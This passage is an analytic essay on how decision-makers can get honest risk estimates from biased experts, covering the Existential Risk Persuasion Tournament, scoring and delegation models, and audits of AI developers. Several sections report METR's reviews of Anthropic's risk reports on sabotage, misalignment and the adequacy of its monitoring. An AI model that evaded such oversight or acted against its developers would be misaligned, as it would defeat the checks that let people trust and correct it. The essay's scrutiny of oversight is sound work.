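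The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and used reciprocal scoring for questions that would resolve later. They also gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

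The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. "Extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion hardly changed either group's view.

Reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. They gave their own credences, which matter most, in answer to a separate question, so they lost nothing by stating an unusual one. This removed the pressure to conform, but it also removed the financial incentive to answer that question carefully or honestly. For the long-run figures, the organisers were in effect relying on participants' good faith.

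In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that bad incentives could explain the results. Most of the prizes were for things other than predicting extinction, and survival would hardly show who had been right. Under Brier's rule at £1,000 a unit, if humanity reached 2100, someone who had said 3% would lose about 90 pence and someone who had said 0.38% would lose about a penny. Alexander also quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, which suggests that the disagreement was sincere. McCluskey found that many others suspected recent AI progress was hype, and thought that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions for anyone to resolve this.

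The gap may also matter less for some decisions than it seems. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that in surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. A participant who only wanted AI to come first in that allocation would have had little need to exaggerate.

### Better predictors of others gave lower risks

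Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compares each group as a whole with the fifth of its members who had the best reciprocal scores.

| Median estimate for 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring fifth | All AI experts | Best-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
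| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to trust the lower figures. Hadshar considers that link plausible but unproven. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts contained only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known their friends' opinions.

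People may also assume that others think as they do. An expert who thought extinction unlikely would then have predicted the superforecasters well by accident. This could explain much of the pattern among the experts, but it fits the superforecasters poorly. The superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave 0.088%, which is further from both groups' medians than the typical superforecaster's 0.38%.

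Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk, which is some evidence that they projected their own views onto others. Someone who inflated their own forecast to influence policy would still have earned the most by predicting everybody else's accurately. The overestimates therefore suggest that these participants honestly held their view and thought it was more common than it was, although a determined campaigner might have inflated both answers to be consistent.

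The same participants gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. Strategic misreporting would also produce this pattern, since a forecaster who wanted to exaggerate would do it where nobody could check. An honest belief that AI will become dangerous only after several decades would produce it too. Long-range forecasts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

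### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend.

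Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

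The four AI results do not establish that the experts are also right about extinction. The results are closely related, so they amount to something more like one surprise than four. Faster progress also makes a catastrophe more likely only to the extent that powerful AI is dangerous, and the groups disagreed about that too. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters said that the arrival of human-level AI by 2070 would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 to 1%, while experts said it would raise theirs to 6%.

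The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. This also weakens the argument for the lower figures. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who predict others well are more accurate in the short run. That might have been a reason to prefer their low estimates of extinction, but people who were more accurate in the short run did not themselves give lower estimates.

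Short-run skill may still be relevant despite the near-zero correlation, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from average ones. A strong correlation would have shown what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, but not that their skill extends that far or that they report as honestly on questions nobody will check.

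### Test questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another way to use questions that have answers. In his "classical model", which researchers have applied to volcanoes and melting ice sheets, experts answer perhaps ten test questions from their own field to which only the analysts know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert believes have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

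Cooke's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right. If an expert answers ten test questions and one true answer falls below the low value, one above the high value and four in each middle range, the expert scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with three below, three above and two in each middle range scores 0.002. Each expert's weight on the real question is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. If the ranges are equally narrow, the well-calibrated expert gets more than 400 times the weight of the overconfident one.

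Unlike reciprocal scoring, Cooke's method doesn't reward conformity, because experts can't earn weight by guessing what their colleagues think. Its test questions can also be much closer to the question of interest than most of the tournament's were. For example, an analyst who wants to know how fast an ice sheet might collapse can ask about ice loss in years that the experts haven't yet seen data for. The method is harder to apply to human extinction, because nobody knows which test questions would be close enough.

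Cooke's method also does nothing to keep an expert honest on the real question. As with the mixture of checkable and uncheckable flood questions described earlier, an expert can answer the test questions honestly and misreport the rest. Here, the honest answers also increase the expert's weight, which makes a later exaggeration more effective. In a weighted average, an expert with 60% of the weight moves the result three times as far as one with 20% who exaggerates by the same amount. The method therefore protects the decision-maker much better from overconfident experts than from strategic ones.

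### Agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for short-run questions that bear more directly on the long-run disagreement. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together, they tried to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

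Asking experts how future evidence would change their credences allows a check that the tournament's original questions did not. Suppose a worried expert with a credence of 20% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030, and says that it would raise their credence to 35%. To be consistent, they must lower it to 15% if the sign doesn't appear, because 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20. A sceptic who says what would raise their credence from 0.12% to 2% makes a similar commitment. In 2030, observers can see whether each expert updates as promised. An expert who always finds a reason not to update may be stubborn rather than dishonest, and one who updates as promised might still have misstated their original credence. But an expert who chooses a figure to influence policy would have to commit publicly to changing it, possibly at a time when the change would hurt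 their cause.

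## When is it better to let a biased expert decide?

A decision-maker who can't get an expert to report their credence honestly can let the expert decide instead. The expert then has nobody to persuade, and so no reason to distort anything, but will take the action they prefer rather than the one the decision-maker would have wanted. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the decision-maker is often better off delegating despite this drawback.

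### A small error every time

In the earlier cheap-talk example, the council wanted a level of protection equal to the adviser's credence, and the adviser wanted 0.05 more. Relying on advice left the council with an average loss of about 0.0159. If the council instead lets the adviser choose the level, the level will always be 0.05 too high (assuming the adviser can go slightly above 1), and the loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. The loss is smaller because the level now reflects everything the adviser knows, although the town always overspends a little.

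A council that ignored the adviser would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12. If it delegated the decision, it would lose the square of the gap, which is smaller than 1/12 as long as the gap is below about 0.29. An adviser with a gap of 0.27 can't credibly say anything, but the council would still do better to let them decide than to decide alone.

Dessein's general condition for delegating is that the gap is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the council already knew the right level to within a range 0.1 wide, it could choose the middle of the range and lose only 0.0008, so it should keep the decision.

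Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who fears a veto has a reason to propose what the decision-maker will accept instead of what the evidence supports, so some of the expert's information is lost. In some cases it is best to give the decision to an intermediary who hears the expert's advice and whose preferences lie between the expert's and the decision-maker's.

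Li and Suen (2004), in *Delegating Decisions to Experts*, conclude that decision-makers should appoint experts who are less partisan than they are. A councillor who strongly favours flood defences, for example, should appoint engineers who favour them less strongly. Li and Suen found that decision-makers with very different preferences will accept a team whose members lean strongly in opposing directions, but will gain little from its expertise. Presumably each extremist gives way only to overwhelming evidence, so the team seldom uses anything weaker.

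### Setting a ceiling

The council can do better still by letting the adviser choose any level up to a ceiling. The best ceiling equals the average credence of the advisers who would hit it, because that is what the council would choose for them itself. With a ceiling of 0.95, advisers hit it when their credence is above 0.90, and credences between 0.90 and 1 average 0.95. In general, the best ceiling for a gap of b is 1 − b, and the council's loss is

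b² − 4b³/3,

which is about 0.0023 when b is 0.05.

| Preference gap | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

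The ceiling makes little difference when the gap is small, but it makes delegation worthwhile with much more biased experts. At a gap of 0.25, where advice is worthless, delegating with the ceiling halves the council's loss compared with deciding alone. The adviser hits the ceiling every time only when the gap reaches 0.5, at which point the council might as well decide alone.

A ceiling stops the adviser from responding to differences among the worst dangers. With a gap of 0.05, the town gets the same protection whether the adviser's credence is 0.91 or 0.99. This is still much better than advice, which gave the town the same protection for every credence above 0.467. If the expert wants less protection than the council does, the limit needs to be a floor instead, such as a minimum height for the wall.

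Bengt Holmström, who began this line of research, proved that a range of permitted actions is the best arrangement in this version of the model. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which this is true more generally, and show that these conditions hold when the expert's and decision-maker's preferences are sufficiently aligned. But Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that if the expert's bias changes sharply with the evidence, the decision-maker may do best to offer just two options.

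A council that wants to keep the final decision can instead rule out some options before it hears the advice. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) found in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* that this improves communication and can be better than delegating. Suppose the gap is 0.25 and the council promises to choose a level of either 0.3125 or 0.6875. The adviser prefers the higher level whenever their credence is above 0.25, and can truthfully say so. The council's loss falls from 0.0833 to about 0.048, compared with 0.0625 under full delegation. The adviser is willing to be honest because both levels are higher than the 0.125 or 0.625 that the council would ideally choose after hearing the advice.

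### When the council should keep the decision

The council gains nothing by delegating if it only has to choose between acting and not acting, and has no information of its own. In the opening example, the adviser wanted flood defences if the risk was above 2.5%, and could credibly say whether it was. If risks above 2.5% average more than 5%, the council should follow a recommendation to build, which leads to the same decision as delegating. If they average less than 5%, it should ignore the recommendation, and delegating would make it worse off.

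The case for delegation also assumes that the adviser would otherwise exaggerate. If the adviser would tell the truth and the council would believe it, the council's loss is zero when it asks for advice and 0.0025 when it delegates. The students in Cai and Wang's experiment revealed more than they would have in equilibrium, so the loss from relying on real advice may be lower than 0.0159.

The council may know something that the adviser doesn't, such as how much disruption residents will accept. Suppose this changes the right level of protection by an amount with a standard deviation of s. Letting the adviser decide without this knowledge adds s² to the council's loss, so advice is better than delegation once s exceeds about 0.12. The council could tell the adviser what it knows, but it would then have a reason to misreport too, because it expects the adviser to set the level 0.05 too high.

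Experts also choose what to find out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) point out that an expert who will make the decision investigates which action suits them best. An expert who must persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount advice based on such research. This can lead the expert to look for information that is equally useful to both of them, in which case asking for advice can be better than letting the expert decide.

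The assumption about losses matters most for catastrophes. When the loss is the square of the error, a gap of 0.05 produces a loss of only 0.0025. But suppose that x is the height of wall needed to keep the water out, that any shortfall floods the town, and that the expert wants the wall 0.05 lower. Delegating to this expert would flood the town every time. A council that always built to the maximum height of 1 would never have a flood, and its average loss from overbuilding would be 1/3. It should therefore do that rather than delegate if the loss from a flood is more than about 1/3. An expert who wanted the wall 0.05 too high would still be a good choice, so for catastrophes the direction of an expert's bias can matter more than its size.

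Delegation also requires the council to keep its promise. If the adviser chooses a level of 0.45, the council can infer that the credence is 0.40 and will be tempted to lower the level to that. An adviser who expects this will start padding again. The council gains 0.0025 by overriding the adviser once, but it loses about 0.0134 on every later decision if later advisers stop trusting it and go back to guarded advice. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004), a decision-maker who deals with a long series of experts can sustain delegation in this way, often by letting them decide up to a threshold. A decision-maker facing a single catastrophic choice has less reason to keep its promise because it has no later decisions to protect.

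These comparisons measure only how close the action comes to what the council wants. If experts and councils disagree about whose losses should count, delegation lets the expert settle that question too, though it isn't about flooding. Voters can remove a council that ignores people downstream, but usually not its hydrologist. A council might reasonably accept a larger expected loss to keep such questions with elected officials, though a ceiling or a short list of permitted options would let it keep some control with a smaller increase in expected loss.

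Decision-makers may also hold on to power because they like having it. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran an experiment in which one participant could keep the right to choose a project or pass it to a partner. Participants often kept it even when they would have earned more by giving it up. The experiment tests Dessein's theory only indirectly, because the partners didn't start out as experts and both sides had to work to find out which project was best. But it suggests that people delegate too little for reasons other than worry about the expert's bias.

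### Companies that judge their own models

AI developers produce the most detailed estimates of their own models' risks, and they mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. Dessein's argument gives this arrangement some support, because developers know far more than any government. But several of the argument's conditions don't hold here. Releasing a model is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to choosing the height of a wall, and a developer's commercial interest usually favors release, which is the dangerous option.

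The preference gap may also be very large, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose releasing a model is worth £1 billion, all of which goes to the company. A disaster would wipe out the company's value of £1 trillion and cost the world £100 trillion. The company would gain from the release at any risk below 0.1%, but the world would gain only if the risk were below 0.001%. The gap would be smaller for an executive who cares about more than profit, but outsiders can't easily tell how much smaller.

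Limits on what a company may do can help, as a minimum wall height does when the expert wants too little protection. But the council can enforce a minimum height because anyone can measure a wall. AI companies' limits usually depend on what their models can do or how risky they are, and the company itself does most of the measuring. A company can also change limits it set for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which any decision-maker gives up by making a commitment.

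### What outside reviewers add

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Anthropic revised the report covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in response to outside questions. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version.

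Anthropic was candid in some respects in its next report, in August 2026. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also disclosed an eleven-month gap in safeguards against biological weapons. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left out the gap.

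The report's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is more troubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

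The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's uncertainty about whether the figure was above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A small difference in a statement matters most near a threshold, as it did for the flood adviser whose credence was 4.9%.

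Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

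Reviews like these turn some of a company's cheap talk into statements that somebody else has checked. They also make it riskier for a company to make public claims that conflict with its internal documents. But they don't change who decides. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic in public is some evidence that it isn't too close, but the point about authority is hard to answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) also notes that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators, and reports that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on an OpenAI model.

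### What reviewers can't show the public

For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither. Anthropic then began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and could not veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report.

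The company could still withhold evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could say which redactions mattered to its conclusions, but readers had to trust its judgment. They couldn't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the evidence, or use it to answer questions that METR didn't ask.

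When a company has good reasons for secrecy, its redactions are also harder to interpret. Suppose readers think a piece of evidence is equally likely to be alarming or harmless, and that the company would redact anything alarming. If it would also redact 10% of harmless evidence, readers who see a redaction should think it 91% likely that the evidence was alarming. If it would redact 80% of harmless evidence because rivals could use it, that probability is only 56%. A company with many real trade secrets can therefore hide bad news among them.

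The reviewers may not see everything. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would give the evidence to people who could act on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and she thinks researchers can't develop them while the evidence stays private. Publishing everything would help rivals, as Anthropic says, but this is a stronger argument against releasing research methods than against releasing evidence of danger.

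### Who picks the auditor?

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By 31 December, each company has to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor its models' safety. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for the companies' controls are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the companies have to hire auditors before they know what the auditors will be checking against.

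An auditor hired by a company may want to be hired again, and so may share the company's bias. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser biased in the same direction added nothing. METR avoided part of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

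Evidence from another industry suggests that how experts are hired matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The recheck would be the hardest part to copy for AI, because inspectors can remeasure a chimney's smoke but have no agreed way to measure the risk from a model.

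## Should advisers be named, and told how their numbers will be used?

A council that can't pay its advisers for accuracy, and won't let them make the decision, still controls how it asks for advice. It can publish or withhold advisers' names, reveal or hide the probability at which it will act, and ask for a probability, a recommendation or both. These choices are easy to make, but some of them can make misreporting worse.

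### Seeing the advice and seeing the outcome

Publishing who said what makes advisers answerable for careless or self-serving estimates, but it gives them a reason to say what people expect a clever expert to say. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing what an expert does and observing the consequences.

In Prat's example, a fund manager buys shares in either established companies or small technology firms, which are equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are able, but managers don't know whether they are. Each manager gets a private signal about which shares will do better. If technology will do better, an able manager's signal always points to technology. If established companies will, it is equally likely to point either way, as other managers' signals always are. A signal that points to technology is therefore evidence of ability,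 and 60% of the managers who get one are able, compared with a third of those whose signal points to established companies.

If investors see only whether the choice succeeded, managers do best by following their readings, and they choose correctly five times in eight. Now suppose investors also see what the manager bought, and expect managers to follow their readings. If technology does better, a manager who bought it looks 67% likely to be able, and one who didn't looks certain not to be. If established companies do better, both look 50% likely to be able. Buying technology is therefore never worse for a manager's reputation than buying established companies, so managers ignore their readings. They are then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about their ability.

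This happens only when one reading is much better evidence of ability than the other. Prat finds that otherwise, seeing the expert's choice helps people judge the expert and does no harm. A named risk estimate is like a visible portfolio. Named experts will be tempted to report a danger if people think spotting hidden dangers takes talent, or to dismiss it if people associate good judgment with dismissing scares.

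Prat also shows that only the fear of being proved wrong deters this behaviour, so the case for concealing what experts say is stronger when nobody will see the outcome. This is a reason not to name advisers on catastrophes. Fox and Van Weelden argue in *Costly transparency* that even visible outcomes may not help if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The hydrologist who gave a reassuring answer despite a 6.7% chance of a flood is an example.

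### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Until 1993, most members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, believed that no outsider would read what they said in meetings. They thought staff erased the tapes of the meetings after using them to prepare minutes. That October, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Greenspan had feared that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

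*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) studied how often members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposals, because formal votes were nearly always close to unanimous. Members disagreed less after 1993, and according to VoxEU's summary of the study, this held after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what 19 members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, for which they had prepared, and then policy, which Greenspan opened with a proposal. The table shows changes in the policy discussion, as a percentage of the average before the change.

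| Policy discussion | Average change | Additional change for a member with 20 years' less experience at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

The average changes are weak evidence, because the economy was changing too and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts. Comparing newer members with more experienced ones gives better evidence, since both groups were discussing the same economy. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. Their language in the policy discussion also became slightly less likely to signal dissent. But when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken disagreement instead, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

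Publication also seems to have made newer members prepare more. When discussing the economy, they cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to their colleagues. Other members, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. However, members can take up a topic without reaching a better decision, and Hansen and colleagues accept that their results don't show that monetary policy improved.

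*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates that publication made members' recommendations more likely to be correct overall, with an improvement in recessions outweighing a deterioration in booms. The main reason was that members suppressed their own leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased, much as biased advisers do in Morris's model. These estimates rely on a detailed model of what members knew and wanted, so they are less direct than counts of questions and statements.

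They also find that publication increased strategic conformity among the governors, who sit on the Fed's board in Washington, and reduced it among the presidents of the regional banks. Members' forecasts show a similar split. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, reports Nakazono's 2013 finding that governors' forecasts tend to stay close to the previous consensus while other members' forecasts move away from it. Nakazono concluded that both groups were behaving strategically. But governors work with the same staff, while regional presidents hear more from local businesses, so some of this pattern could come from differences in information rather than strategy.

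### Committees in the laboratory

Laboratory evidence is mixed on how much concern for reputation distorts a committee's decisions. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) had two-person committees choose whether to go ahead with a risky project. Each member received a signal about the project, and conflicting signals meant that at least one member had low ability. The project was then not worth the risk, but theory predicts that members who care about their reputations will sometimes go ahead anyway to hide their disagreement. Evaluators did think better of committees that went ahead. But committees whose pay depended on the evaluators' opinions went ahead despite conflicting signals no more often than committees whose pay didn't.

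Renes and Visser also found that evaluators learned considerably more about members' ability when members could say how confident they were, although theory predicts that such statements will be worthless if members care about their reputations. They cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes that supports Greenspan's fear. In it, making deliberations public stifled the exchange of information and made members unwilling to change their minds. In another experiment they cite, by Mattozzi and Nakaguma, whether secrecy or openness worked better depended on how members differed in ability and bias.

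A council has more reason to name advisers if it suspects them of pushing a policy than if it suspects them of timidity, because an adviser with a stake in the decision can exaggerate more safely when nobody knows who gave the estimate. One compromise is to collect estimates privately before the advisers meet, publish the figures without names, and have a third party keep the names so that somebody can check the advisers' records later. This won't do much to hide who gave which figure on a panel of five specialists who know one another's views.

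### Declaring an interest

A council can also require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that this can backfire. In their experiment, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had examined the jar more closely. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if it was disclosed. Guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 when the incentive was secret.

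Disclosing a conflict of interest gives advisers a reason to exaggerate more, because they expect their audience to discount their advice. It may also ease their consciences. In later work, the same researchers found that people considered biased advice more acceptable when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflicting incentive were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Sah later found that disclosure can reduce bias where professional norms put the client first. A council may therefore gain more from using declared conflicts to choose advisers than from trying to correct their advice for bias, especially since it rarely knows how large the correction should be.

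### Hiding the threshold

The flood adviser with a credence of 3% reports 6% because the town acts above 5%. If the adviser loses nothing by exaggerating, keeping the threshold secret would make the misstatement larger. The adviser wouldn't know how far to exaggerate, so they would report a number high enough to pass any plausible threshold. If they think the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, they will say 10%.

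Keeping the threshold secret works better on an adviser who dislikes lying. Suppose an adviser believes the risk is 3%, and getting the defences built is worth £200 to them. Misstating the risk by one percentage point troubles them as much as losing £10, and this discomfort grows with the square of the misstatement, so two points trouble them as much as losing £40. If they know the threshold is 5%, they will exaggerate by about two points to get the defences. If they think every threshold from 0 to 10% is equally likely, each extra point raises their chance of getting the defences by only 10 percentage points, which is worth £20 to them. That outweighs the £10 of discomfort from the first point but not the further £30 from the second, so they report 4% and the town correctly does nothing.

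However, secrecy gives other advisers a new reason to lie. An adviser with the same preferences but a credence of 7% would report honestly if they knew the threshold was 5%. They want the defences nine times as much as an adviser with a credence of 3%, because their expected net benefit is 0.07 × 40 − 1 = 1.8 rather than 0.2. If the threshold is secret, they will report 10%. The town would have built the defences anyway, but the false figure could mislead anyone who later uses it for another decision.

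The threshold may also be hard to keep secret. An adviser can work it out if they know what protection costs and how large a loss it averts.

### Fixing the threshold first

Decision-makers can also be dishonest, as when a council waits to see the estimates and then sets a threshold that justifies what it already wanted to do. Advisers who expect this have a further reason to exaggerate.

Setting the threshold first prevents this, and lets the adviser argue openly for counting a larger loss. If the council agrees, the threshold falls to 2.5%, and an honest report of 3% is enough to get the defences built. If it refuses, the adviser knows exactly what number to exceed. The council could therefore debate the losses openly, settle the threshold in private, and give it to an outsider in a sealed envelope to be opened after the estimates are submitted. This commits the council without giving the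 adviser an exact target, although the adviser can still guess at it from the debate.

### Asking for a distribution, or for evidence

A full distribution is harder to distort than a single number. Suppose a town floods when the river rises above 5 metres, and the adviser thinks the chance of the river passing a given height in any year halves with every extra half metre, from 24% at 3.5 metres to 3% at 5 metres. If the adviser doubles every figure to get 6% at 5 metres, they must also report a 48% chance at 3.5 metres. The river would then be expected to pass 3.5 metres in about 19 years out of 40 instead of 10, and the council can check this against the town's records.

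A careful adviser would not change the figure for 3.5 metres, but would claim that the chance halves only every 0.75 metres above that. This also gives 6% at 5 metres. The two curves differ most in relative terms at the greatest heights, where there are fewest records to check. At 4.25 metres, for example, the honest curve implies three or four such years in 40 and the false one about five, too small a difference to expose the lie. If the council has a panel, it can take the median at each height. That removes some incentives to misreport, but this adviser would still want a lower threshold.

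The council can also ask why the adviser thinks the chance falls so slowly, and request the data and calculations, which are not cheap talk because others can check them. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if an adviser can withhold evidence but not fake it, a sufficiently sceptical listener can get all of it. The council should assume that anything missing would have weakened the case for defences. An adviser whose missing records are only slightly reassuring then gains by producing them. The council can infer that any records still withheld are more reassuring, which gives more advisers a reason to disclose, until none gains by withholding anything.

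This works only if the council knows what evidence the adviser has. It also can't make advisers reveal a judgment that rests on experience instead of documents, as much advice on unprecedented catastrophes does. The adviser may still choose the assumptions that give the highest answer, but another expert can now rerun the calculation with different ones.

### Separating estimates from recommendations

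A council could ask one group how likely a flood is and another what to do about it. The first group then doesn't have to defend a policy, and the second can argue openly about whose losses should count. But if the adviser with a credence of 3% joins the first group, they will still want the defences and can still report 6%. Separating the two questions works best if the estimators have little stake in the decision, or if the council asks them about something with many uses, such as river heights.

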